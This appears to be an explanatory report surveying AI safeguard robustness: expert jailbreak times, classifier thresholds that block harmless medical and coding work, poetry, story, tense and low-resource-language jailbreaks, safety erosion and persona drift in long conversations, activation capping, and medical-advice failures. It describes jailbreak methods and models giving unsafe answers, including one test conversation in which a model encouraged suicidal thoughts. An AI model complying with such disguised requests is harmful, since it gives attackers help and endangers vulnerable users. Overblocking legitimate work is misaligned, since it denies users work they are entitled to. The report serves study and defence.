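Biology is among the best-defended subjects. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies (2025) says a jailbreak takes about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Companies find it easier to block a subject with few harmless uses, and some build extra classifiers only for the dangers they consider most serious. As with prompt injection, robustness depends more on how much effort a company puts into its defences than on the model's capability.

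These times are useful for comparing systems but don't show how long a defence will last. They come from a small group of specialists, and a method that takes days to develop may take minutes to reuse. Automation could also reduce the human effort needed. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute introduced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Trajectory Labs spent about five days trying to apply it to Fable 5's safeguards. The attempt produced some forbidden answers to single questions but no universal jailbreak.

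Later in 2026, the institute tested GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute's experts found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in long agentic tasks. They had not found such a jailbreak for Fable 5 by the time it was released, but they had little time and were still making progress.

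### How often the model itself refuses

OpenAI publishes separate results for its models without the classifiers around them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI credits new training methods for the increase.

An 8.5% failure rate still leaves a lot for the classifiers to catch, especially when an attacker keeps trying.

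The comparison with older models is also biased in Astra's favour in at least some tests. For the fixed set of jailbreaks in Astra's system card, which covers biology and violence as well as cybersecurity, OpenAI had attacking models write prompts designed to break earlier GPT models, so those models would be expected to score low. OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker that was not used in Astra's training, to check that Astra had learned more than the attacks it trained on, and Astra still refused most of those.

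OpenAI also tested Astra against attackers that adapt over several turns, and counted a success only if the model withstood every attempt. Astra did better than earlier models, even though these attackers were quite different from those in its training.

This progress stopped in November, when GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol proved less resistant to jailbreaks. Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI only partly made up for this by changing what the models refuse. The two models were also OpenAI's most capable yet at cybersecurity, so a successful jailbreak could do more damage.

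These rates cannot be compared with the 5% from Anthropic's automated red-teamer, because Anthropic tested the whole system, including its classifiers, on tasks that could take hundreds of turns, while OpenAI's figures cover only the model.

### Harmless requests that the classifiers block

A classifier scores how dangerous each exchange looks, and the developer chooses the score at which the classifier blocks an exchange. Lowering this threshold stops more attacks but also more legitimate work. Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's threshold low enough to block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls this extra range of blocked requests a "safety margin", and made it much larger than in any earlier release.

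The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. A disguise that makes requests look slightly safer may get a harmless request past the classifiers, while a dangerous one still scores above the threshold. Anthropic thinks all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by the end of June were of this minor kind.

These safeguards also restrict legitimate users. At launch, Fable 5 passed most biology and chemistry questions to Opus 4.8, including those from researchers working on new medicines. The classifier that Anthropic added after Amazon's report flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Users had complained that the model was too restrictive even before the suspension, according to The Decoder. An answer from Opus 4.8 is better than a refusal, but security professionals who need the stronger model have to apply for special access.

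The safeguards also reduce users' privacy. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, including that of business customers, so that it can investigate attacks spread over many requests. It says it won't train models on this data.

OpenAI has made a similar tradeoff. Its safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models, and OpenAI lets users retry blocked requests on a less capable model. It also warned that Astra's safety checks might interrupt long tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

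### Why open-weight models lack the outer layer

All these classifiers run on the developer's servers. When a company releases a model's weights, anyone can download the model and run it without the classifiers. According to the UK AI Security Institute, basic techniques can also cheaply remove a model's trained refusals. The developer can't fix a weakness in copies that other people already have, see misuse, or ban the accounts responsible. Davies estimates that open-weight models are about 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

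A developer could instead remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. The institute describes early evidence that this can work without harming useful abilities, but it isn't clear how precisely developers can target the material or how well the method works in practice.

Classifiers on closed models therefore mostly give defenders time. The institute's December 2025 report cited estimates that open-weight models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. During that period, defenders can use the new abilities to find and repair flaws before attackers have a comparable model without safeguards.

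## Harmful requests reworded as poems or put in rarer languages

Experts needed hours or days to jailbreak the best-defended systems, but in 2025 many leading models answered harmful requests that had simply been rewritten as poems. *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 25 models from nine companies. Each model received each poem once, with no follow-up, under its provider's default safety settings.

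A harmful request reworded as a poem is both a jailbreak and a distribution shift. The request keeps its meaning, but its form differs from the plain prose that probably makes up most of the training examples for refusals. The model can still interpret the poem because its general training included plenty of verse. It can therefore understand harmful requests in some forms that it hasn't reliably learned to refuse, a gap known as mismatched generalisation.

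### The same requests in prose and in verse

The researchers wrote 20 poems by hand, in English and Italian, about weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and AI systems escaping human control. On average, the models gave unsafe answers to 62% of them. The paper reports no results for prose versions of these 20 requests, so the 62% alone doesn't show how much the verse contributed.

A larger test used 1,200 harmful requests from AILuminate, a safety benchmark that covers 12 kinds of harm, from hate speech to weapons. A language model rewrote each request in verse, and the researchers gave both versions to every model. The share of unsafe answers (the average loss R) rose from R(P) = 8.08% on the prose requests (P) to R(Q) = 43.07% on the verse requests (Q), although what the user wanted had hardly changed.

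Three open-weight language models classified each answer as safe or unsafe by majority vote. People also labelled 600 of the answers and settled the disputed cases. Their labels closely matched those of the models. An answer counted as unsafe if it gave instructions or technical help, or if it simply went along with a harmful request.

The table shows the share of unsafe answers, averaged over each company's models.

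| Company | 1,200 requests in prose | The same requests in verse | 20 hand-written poems |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 10% | 72% | 92% |
| Mistral AI | 22% | 71% | 87% |
| Google | 9% | 66% | 88% |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 6% | 62% | 80% |
| Moonshot | 6% | 52% | 75% |
| Meta | 8% | 47% | 70% |
| xAI | 12% | 35% | 40% |
| OpenAI | 2% | 9% | 26% |
| Anthropic | 2% | 5% | 30% |
| All 25 models | 8% | 43% | 62% |

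How often a model gave unsafe answers depended more on which company made it than on its size or whether its weights were public. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe answers to all 20 hand-written poems, while OpenAI's GPT-5 did so for two. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave unsafe answers to 0.6% of the 1,200 requests when they were in verse and 2.3% when they were in prose. Safety training can therefore cover verse, at least when a machine writes it.

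Hand-written poems succeeded against Anthropic's models 30% of the time, compared with 5% for model-written poems. People may write more effective poems than models do, but the hand-written poems also covered different subjects, and the study can't separate the two explanations.

Smaller models often refused more than larger ones from the same company. GPT-5 nano answered none of the 20 poems, GPT-5 mini answered one and GPT-5 answered two. Each gap is a single poem, but the three models came in the same order on the larger set. Bisconti and colleagues suggest that a small model may not understand the request in a poem. If so, its refusals don't indicate better safety training and may disappear as small models improve.

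Before publication, the researchers warned the companies whose models they had tested. Only Anthropic replied, according to eWeek's *AI’s Safety Barriers Undermined by Poetic Jailbreaks*.

### What the models recognise

It was still unclear why verse worked when DW's *AI language models duped by poems* (2025) covered the study that December. In a follow-up from the same laboratory, *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (2026), Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues looked for an explanation in one open-weight model, Qwen3-14B. They removed poetic features such as rhyme and metre from poems and added them to prose. No single feature explained the effect. Verse seemed to work because it combined many unusual features with softer vocabulary that lacked the words most likely to trigger a refusal.

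The researchers also trained probes on the model's attention patterns, which record how strongly each new token draws on earlier ones. A probe could distinguish verse from prose 98.5% of the time, but could correctly predict whether the answer would be unsafe only about 66% of the time. The model clearly processes verse differently from prose, but the lower accuracy on safety is less informative because the model may process harmful content in parts of the network that the researchers did not examine.

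Other evidence suggests that a model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) reports that models refuse less often in languages with little training text, even though it is still possible to detect inside the model that the request is harmful. In Qwen2.5-7B, adding an internal signal taken from widely used languages restored refusals. If this holds for larger models, developers may not need to teach a model what is harmful separately in every language.

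### Rarer languages in 2023 and the past tense in 2024

In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) translated 520 harmful requests into 12 languages with Google Translate, gave them to GPT-4, and translated the answers back for people to label. GPT-4 complied with fewer than 1% of the requests in English but 53% in Zulu. An attacker who tried each request in four low-resource languages could get an answer to 79% of them, compared with 11% for four major languages, including Mandarin and Arabic.

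The researchers told OpenAI before they published. They also pointed out that around 1.2 billion people speak low-resource languages, so the gap affects ordinary users as well as attackers trying to disguise harmful requests.

The second weakness can also be exploited without translation, by changing a request's tense. *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2024) used a language model to turn 100 harmful requests into questions about the past. GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, answered 1% of the direct requests. It answered 57% of the past-tense versions with one attempt each and 88% within 20 attempts, or 65% when scored by a second automatic judge. Questions about the future also worked, but less often (61% by the first judge). The past tense may work because models treat historical questions as harmless curiosity.

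GPT-4o already resisted an older attack that used strings of characters found by an automated search on another model. These strings worked on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 1% of requests to GPT-4o. OpenAI had evidently made progress against this known attack, but changing a request's tense, which any user could do, still worked.

### Where the gap has closed

Translation alone now works much less often on some models. Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, tested seven commercial models from 2024 and 2025 in Afrikaans, Kiswahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu. Only DeepSeek's model gave harmful answers to more than 10% of single requests in any language, with a high of 17.4% in isiZulu. GPT-4's 53% in Zulu came from a different set of requests, but the difference is large enough to suggest real improvement. The test used only 47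 requests, so one answer changes a model's rate by about two percentage points.

In *LSR* (2026), a benchmark for West African languages, models refused about 90% of harmful requests in English but only 35% to 55% in the four West African languages tested. This result is less favourable than Marx and Dunaiski's, which may be partly because *LSR* counts refusals and they count harmful answers. A model that misunderstands a request and replies with nonsense has not refused, but it has not given a harmful answer either. The two studies also tested different languages, so some of the drop in refusals may reflect more harmful answers in the West African languages.

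*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), a broader test in which human reviewers made the final judgments, found that safeguards were only slightly weaker in other languages than in English. Protection against jailbreaks was the weakest area.

Jailbreaks in another major language can also succeed more or less often than in English. In *Same Model, Different Weakness*, Ford, Van Doren and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 363 jailbreak scenarios in English and Mexican Spanish, with and without images. Native speakers rated the answers, and a jailbreak counted as successful if the answer was rated even mildly harmful.

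| Model | English, text only | English, with image | Spanish, text only | Spanish, with image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.6% | 10.9% | 12.3% | 10.5% |
| GPT-5 | 17.7% | 18.6% | 10.5% | 12.0% |
| Qwen Omni | 30.5% | 31.9% | 36.4% | 34.8% |
| Pixtral Large | 55.4% | 45.5% | 33.3% | 30.7% |

The weakest model was Pixtral Large in English and Qwen Omni in Spanish. A company that chose between them on English results alone could pick the worse model for its Mexican customers. Different people rated the results in each language, which may explain part of the gap between each model's English and Spanish results, but not why the ranking changed.

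Overall, attacks using images succeeded about as often as text attacks (24.4% against 26.0%), but results varied by kind of attack. Role-play was much less effective in Spanish than in English, while attacks that relied on explicit images were more effective in Spanish.

### Speech and the sound of the speaker

Models that refuse plainly harmful requests in text generally also refuse them in speech. *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared written and spoken versions of the same requests. Gemini 3 Pro refused 82.5% of harmful requests in English text and 92.1% in clean audio.

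Gemini 3 Pro's protection of secrets in writing did not carry over to speech. When a request contained a credential such as an account number or an access key, the model repeated it in 24% of written cases but in 81% of spoken ones with varied voices and background noise. The secret was in the user's own request, so repeating it is mainly a danger when someone else can hear or see the answer.

The models did worst when the danger lay in how a request sounded. In one test, a child's voice asked for help with something suitable only for adults, such as using a power drill. Gemini 3 Pro took the speaker's age into account 39.5% of the time, and GPT-4o Audio never did. Given the same words as text, with a note that the speaker was a child, the best of the strong text models tested responded appropriately 92.5% of the time. The leading speech models could usually identify a child's voice when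 asked, so their problem was mostly that they didn't use this information. A child's spoken request is a distribution shift, with no attack involved, for a model that learned caution from written text.

Gemini 3 Flash labelled 78.4% of the benchmark's written jailbreaks unsafe when asked to classify them, but refused only 17.4% when it received them as requests. Like the findings on low-resource languages, this suggests that recognising harm and refusing to help are partly separate abilities.

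### How much the judges overcount

Success rates for these attacks depend heavily on what counts as success. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, translated 50 harmful requests into low-resource languages and gave them to three small open-weight models. When any answer without a standard refusal phrase counted as a success, the attack worked 96.0% of the time. Under a stricter test, based on how specific and convincing each answer was, the rate was 2.7%. In one sample of 50 answers, 31 merely translated the request back into English.

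This is a strong reason to distrust counts based on refusal phrases, but it doesn't invalidate the earlier results on GPT-4. Yong and colleagues had people label the answers, with a separate category for nonsense and mere translations. GPT-4 was also far better at these languages than the small models in the later test.

The prose result limits how much wrong flags could have inflated the rate for verse in the poetry study. The judges flagged 8.08% of answers to prose prompts as unsafe. If they flag unsafe answers at least as often as safe ones, they wrongly flagged at most 8.08% of the safe answers. Wrong flags could then account for no more than about 8 of the 43 percentage points for verse. This assumes that the judges make the same errors on both forms, but a vague or figurative answer to a poem may be harder to judge.

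Sorokoletova and colleagues had people verify the labels for Qwen3-14B, and unsafe answers still rose from 10.4% in prose to 46.9% in verse. But verse made almost no difference in a smaller set of 20 pairs that the researchers labelled entirely by hand, where seven poems and six prose requests got unsafe answers. The evidence for an effect of verse therefore comes mainly from the machine-written poems, and the 62% for hand-written ones may be due in large part to the choice of requests.

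### Whether the answers help a wrongdoer

An unsafe answer may be of little use to an attacker. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that OpenAI's o1 models often responded to past-tense requests with generic information instead of what the attacker wanted. Yong and colleagues noticed that GPT-4's harmful answers in low-resource languages were less detailed than those from an English jailbreak. The poetry study did not measure usefulness, so it can't show how many answers would have given an attacker help that was hard to find elsewhere.

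How accurate and detailed an answer must be to cause harm depends on the request. Someone trying to build a weapon needs accurate technical detail, so a vague answer to a poem may be useless to them. For a request to write a message impersonating a bank, almost any fluent answer would work. The same is true of much of the AILuminate benchmark, which includes hate speech and defamation, where the text itself is harmful.

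### Patching one style at a time

Developers can fix this kind of weakness once they know about it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained GPT-3.5 Turbo further on a mixture of ordinary conversations and refusals of past-tense requests. When refusals made up 5% of the mixture, the attack success rate on new requests fell from 74% to zero, but the model also refused 22% of harmless requests on sensitive topics, up from 3%. At 2%, it refused only 6% of the harmless requests, but the attack still worked 24% of the time. The researchers expected more training data to improve this tradeoff.

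Training a model to refuse harmful requests in one style may not protect it against another. Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales*, hid harmful requests in short stories and tested them on the same 25 models and a newer one. The average success rate was 71.3%. For some models that had resisted the hand-written poems, the rate was much higher with stories, rising from 10% to 43% for GPT-5 and from 10% to 33% for Claude Haiku 4.5. These comparisons are rough because the stories and poems contained different requests. The paper also gives 71.3% as the rate for all 40 stories in one place and for the ten most successful in others, so the rate across all 40 may be lower.

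Bisconti and colleagues conclude that there are too many literary forms for developers to block one by one. That is a convincing argument against a list of forbidden styles, but broader training may still help. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had the lowest average rates in both studies, and nothing suggests that either company had trained specifically against these poems or stories.

Filters that examine only the request can miss reworded harmful requests, just as the model can. OpenAI's filters for the o1 models blocked 78% of direct harmful requests but only 27% of the past-tense versions. The poetry study did not test extra safety layers, such as the classifiers around Claude Fable 5. Safety layers that also screen the model's answer or its internal activity have a second chance to detect harm hidden by the style of the request.

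## Long conversations in which safeguards weaken

A conversation can gradually move away from a model's training and test data without anyone disguising a request. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that ChatGPT's safeguards for people in distress are more reliable in short exchanges, and that as a conversation grows, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might refer a user to a crisis line at the first mention of suicide, but much later in the same conversation give an answer that its training should have prevented.

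### The company's statement and the family's lawsuit

OpenAI published the statement on 26 August 2025, after The New York Times reported on a lawsuit by Matt and Maria Raine. Edwards (2025) reports in *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"* that their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide that April after extensive interactions with ChatGPT. The Raines allege in the suit that ChatGPT contributed to his death.

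That is the family's allegation, and OpenAI did not address it in its statement. The company referred only to "recent heartbreaking cases" of people using ChatGPT in acute crises, named no one, and did not concede that a weakened safeguard had caused any particular death.

The statement is good evidence on the narrower technical question, because a company has little reason to invent a weakness in its own product. But OpenAI gave no figures for how often the safeguards failed or after how many messages. It also acknowledged that its classifiers had let some harmful answers through, usually because they rated the content as less serious than it was.

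### How a conversation changes the model's input

When a user sends a first message, the model receives the system prompt s and the message u₁. By turn t, it receives

Cₜ = ⟨s, u₁, r₁, u₂, r₂, …, uₜ⟩,

where r₁, r₂ and so on are its own earlier replies. A tester can write a list of first messages in advance and try them on every model. Later inputs are harder to prepare, because they depend on what the model has already written. A saved conversation with an old model may therefore be a poor test of a new one, which would have answered differently and led the user elsewhere.

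Language models have mostly been tested on single messages that contain the whole task, according to Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. Less is known about how long the conversations in safety training are. If most of them were short, that would explain why OpenAI's safeguards worked best in short exchanges.

Even if a model's safeguards don't weaken, a long conversation also gives it more chances to fail, just as repeated attempts give an attacker more chances to succeed. If each reply had an independent 0.5% chance of being unsafe, about 39% of conversations with 100 replies would contain at least one unsafe reply. OpenAI described a worse problem, in which the chance of each reply being unsafe rises as the conversation goes on. To separate the two effects, a tester would have to compare failure rates in early and late replies.

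### Tasks that arrive in pieces

Laban and colleagues measured how much a model's performance falls when a user explains a task over several messages. They took 600 instructions from existing benchmarks for six kinds of task, including writing code, solving maths problems and summarising documents. They split each instruction into pieces, with the general aim first and one more detail in each later piece. For example, a user might ask for a reply to a supplier, then give a maximum price, and then the delivery date.

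Another language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. The researchers tested 15 models, with ten runs for each instruction. They compared these conversations with single messages that contained either the original instruction or all the pieces as bullet points.

Models given the bulleted list scored 95.1% as high as they did with the original instruction, so splitting it had lost little information. When the same pieces arrived over several turns, scores fell by 39% on average. Every model did worse, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1, which were among the best at the time. The two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others.

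To find out whether the models had lost ability or reliability, the researchers examined the ten scores for each instruction. They defined aptitude A as the 90th percentile of these scores, which is roughly what a model achieves in a good run. Unreliability U is the gap between good and bad runs:

U = 90th percentile − 10th percentile.

Aptitude fell by 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%. On the same instruction, a good run scored about 50 points higher than a bad one. The models could still do most of the tasks, but their success varied greatly from one conversation to the next. Reducing the randomness of a model's word choice helped much less than it did with single messages.

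Laban and colleagues found that models often attempted a full answer too early, filled the gaps with guesses and kept relying on them after the user supplied the facts. In Ana's case, the assistant might draft the reply with an invented price and keep it in later drafts.

A comparison on four of the tasks supports this explanation particularly well. GPT-4o scored 90.9 when it received only the list of pieces, but 76.6 when a user restated all the pieces at the end of a conversation. The last message contained the same information in both cases, so the earlier conversation, including GPT-4o's own answers, apparently lowered its score by about 14 points.

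The study is weaker evidence about the effect of length itself. In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, performance became unreliable when the instruction was split into just two pieces, and splitting it into as many as eight made little further difference. The study measured ability, not safety. A model that relies too heavily on its own wrong answers may also treat an overly permissive reply as a precedent, but the study did not test this.

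A later paper, *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), disagrees about the cause. It argues that models misjudge what the user intends rather than lose underlying ability, which fits the small fall in aptitude.

Models perform worse when they receive information over several messages than when they receive it in one, but training can close much of this gap, at least in small models. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained a copy of each model that received the information in pieces to behave like a copy that received it all at once. Models with 3 to 14 billion parameters recovered 92% to 100% of their single-message performance. The researchers write that even frontier models still have the gap.

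### Drift away from the assistant character

Safety training teaches a model what to refuse and also gives it a character, that of a helpful and harmless assistant. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) examined the internals of three open-weight models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, to see whether they stay in that character.

The researchers first had each model play 275 roles, such as consultant, jester and ghost, and answer the same 240 questions in each role. They recorded the model's internal activity, a long list of numbers for each token, and averaged it for every role. They did the same for the model's ordinary answers as an assistant. The Assistant Axis is the difference between the two:

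v = (average activity as the assistant) − (average activity across the other roles).

The researchers could then measure how far along this direction the model's internal activity lay during any later reply. A high value means the activity resembles the model's usual activity as an assistant, and a falling value indicates drift.

Three other AI models played users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations for each of four subjects. The measure stayed in the assistant's normal range in conversations about coding or writing. It fell much further in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical ones about the nature of AI. All three tested models drifted this way, whichever AI played the user.

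Low values often followed messages in which users disclosed emotional vulnerability or pressed the model to reflect on its own workings. Requests to write in a particular author's voice had a similar effect. Practical questions and well-defined tasks kept the measure high.

The content of the user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it moved from the previous reply. Drift therefore did not simply build up with each turn, and a practical question might bring a model back quickly. Conversation length still matters indirectly, because people often reach painful or unusual subjects only after talking for a while, and each message responds to the ones before it.

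To see whether drift led to harm, the researchers gave the models a role in the first turn and a harmful question in the second. The further a model was from the assistant character after the first turn, the more often it answered the harmful question. The correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52, so distance from the assistant character accounted for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation. Models playing an angel and models playing a demon were about equally far from the assistant character, but those playing the demon gave more harmful answers. Models that stayed close to the assistant character very rarely gave harmful answers, so the measure may be more useful as a warning sign than as a prediction of harm.

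### Holding the measure within bounds

Lu and colleagues also tried to prevent drift with a method they call activation capping. While the model writes, software checks its internal activity h against a minimum value τ on the axis and corrects it if it is too low:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0).

Here ⟨h, v⟩ is the position of h along the axis. If it is above τ, the minimum is zero and nothing changes. If it is below τ, the correction raises it to τ without changing the rest of the activity. The best results came from setting τ near the assistant's typical value and applying the correction in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

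Capping cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering overall scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. This is encouraging because many defences make a model less useful. But the researchers chose the settings that did best on these same tests, so the results may somewhat overstate how well capping works.

The 60% reduction was also measured on jailbreaks that order the model to adopt a harmful character. Those jailbreaks worked 65% to 89% of the time without capping, so a substantial share still worked with it. The evidence for long conversations consists of individual cases. In one, Llama 3.3 70B drifted while talking with a simulated user in distress and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. Capping reduced the harm in that conversation, but a few cases can't show how often it would do so.

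### OpenAI's tests with simulated users

OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model in October 2025 after working with mental health experts. OpenAI says it also began moving sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones and added reminders to take breaks. The Decoder reports that ChatGPT's compliance with OpenAI's standards in conversations about suicide rose from 77% to 91%. OpenAI said the updated model was over 95% reliable in longer, difficult conversations.

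The company's system cards now include a harder test. An AI plays a user in an extended conversation and responds to what the model writes, so the test can reach the kinds of input that a fixed list of messages misses. A grader then checks every reply, where OpenAI's standard tests check only the last one. OpenAI's August 2026 results give these shares of safe replies:

| Model in ChatGPT | Mental health | Emotional reliance | Self-harm |
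|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 98.4% | 98.7% | 81.6% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 99.6% | 96.5% | 83.9% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | 98.1% | 98.8% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 99.1% | 98.9% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | 98.1% | 96.1% | 90.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August | 97.7% | 96.5% | 91.1% |

The clearest improvement is in self-harm, where unsafe replies fell from 18.4% for GPT-5.3 Instant to 9.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the June update had reached 3.3%, so the rate tripled with Sol, the next model. OpenAI confirmed that this increase was statistically significant. It saw no matching increase in undesirable replies when it tried Sol with real users, and it planned to investigate the discrepancy.

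OpenAI's standard self-harm test barely showed the decline, with scores of 93.7% for the June update and 93.4% for Sol. A developer who relied on that test would have missed it, which is a strong argument for testing whole conversations.

These rates don't apply to ordinary use, because OpenAI built the tests around cases its models handled badly, made the simulated users adversarial and switched off the safeguards outside the model. But a rate per reply can make a conversation look safer than it is. If 90.1% of replies were safe and failures were independent, only about 35% of ten-reply conversations would be free of unsafe replies. Failures probably cluster in certain conversations, so the true share would be higher, but OpenAI doesn't report it.

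A related problem is recognising danger that shows in a conversation as a whole but not in any single message. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, released in September, on conversations about self-harm and violence where this is typically the case, and reports significant gains over earlier models on every set of these conversations. It also tested a safeguard that combines warning signs from separate conversations, a goal it had named in its August 2025 statement.

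Outside assessments have been less favourable. In October 2026, the child safety group Common Sense Media called ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk after finding failures in five areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). That verdict covers the product in general, so it is only indirect evidence about long conversations.

### Anthropic's results with and without a system prompt

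Anthropic counts a conversation as a success only if the model behaves appropriately from beginning to end. Its experts write a description of a user's personality, aims and tactics, and an older Claude model plays that user. Some of these simulated users steer towards harm on purpose, as in a multi-turn jailbreak. Anthropic's September 2026 system card gives these results for Claude Fable 5.1, the successor to Fable 5:

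| Subject | Single messages, no system prompt | Whole conversations, no system prompt | Whole conversations in Anthropic's Claude app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 99.3% | 60% | 94% |
| Child safety | 99.9% | 84% | 100% |
| Elections | 99.7% | 90% | 88% |

Anthropic warns against comparing subjects, because each has its own grading rules. Results for single messages and conversations also need to be compared with care. Conversations give a model more chances to fail, but this is unlikely to explain the whole gap. If each reply about suicide or self-harm had an independent 0.7% chance of failing, it would take about 73 replies for the share of faultless conversations to drop to 60%. However, the conversation test also has more difficult simulated users and a stricter standard, since a reply can be harmless without being appropriate.

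The model itself has not clearly improved on conversations about suicide and self-harm. Without a system prompt, Fable 5 scored 58% and Claude Opus 5 69%, with overlapping margins of error of 9 to 14 percentage points. Anthropic's reviewers did find some improvements. For example, Fable 5.1 was more likely than its predecessor to ask users directly whether they were having suicidal thoughts. However, it sometimes validated users' fears about seeking help, even while encouraging them to seek it.

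The reviewers also found that in long conversations on various subjects, the model sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. OpenAI had described similar behaviour a year earlier, and Anthropic lists it as an area for further work.

Most of the protection in the Claude app comes from its system prompt, which includes specific instructions for conversations about self-harm. With the prompt, the share of self-harm conversations handled appropriately rose from 60% to 94%. For elections, the scores with and without the prompt were within the margin of error. A company that builds its own product on the same model doesn't get these instructions automatically, so Anthropic encourages developers to add comparable safeguards wherever users may be in distress.

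## Medical questions that differ from the exam

Researchers have mostly tested models' medical knowledge on exam questions, which contain every relevant fact and usually offer a short list of answers. A person who asks a chatbot about a bad headache types a sentence or two and may not know which symptoms matter. In the notation used earlier for average loss, exam questions come from P and this person's message comes from Q, even though the person isn't attacking the chatbot or asking for anything forbidden.

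### The same models with and without users

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured the effect in a randomised study of 1,298 people in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about conditions ranging from a common cold to a blood clot in the lung, and agreed on the right response to each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that a person in each scenario should consider.

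Each participant imagined being the patient, chose a course of action and named the medical conditions that led to that choice. Some did this with GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which are now old models. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and trusted health websites.

When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group was about as good at choosing a course of action and significantly better at naming conditions. Its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, which works out to a success rate of a little under half.

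### Where the information was lost

Some of the loss came from what users told the models. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model. Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, and in 16 of them the user's first message contained only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later. Some users also narrowed the question, for example by asking whether stress could be the cause.

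Small differences in wording also changed the advice users received. Two users described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar messages. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

A relevant condition came up in about two thirds of conversations but in only about a third of users' final answers, so roughly half of the users who received a correct suggestion did not use it. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were correct. The conditions in users' final answers were correct only slightly more often (38.7%), which suggests that users couldn't tell the good suggestions from the bad ones.

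Only the first loss is a distribution shift for the model, because the input was unlike the complete cases it had handled well. The second is a failure to communicate the answer, which no test of the model alone can measure.

Tests with simulated users also understated the problem. When GPT-4o played the patients, 60.7% of final answers named a relevant condition, and the scores for individual scenarios were unrelated to those of real people. OpenAI and Anthropic also use simulated users to test long conversations. Their simulations are newer and serve a different purpose, but this result is a good reason to check them against real conversations.

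### When the familiar answer is missing

Models can also do worse on questions that keep the exam format. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took 100 questions from MedQA, a widely used set of multiple-choice medical exam questions, and replaced each correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice in 68 of them, and the researchers tested six models on both versions of those 68.

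In the published example, the original correct answer was "Reassurance". A similar, invented question might describe a healthy two-day-old baby with a harmless rash and ask whether the doctor should choose antibiotics, an antiviral drug, a skin biopsy or reassurance. The changed version replaces reassurance with "None of the other answers". A doctor who knows that the rash needs no treatment can still reject the other three options, but a model that has mainly learned to associate such descriptions with the word "reassurance" may choose one of them.

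| Model | Original questions | Changed questions | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

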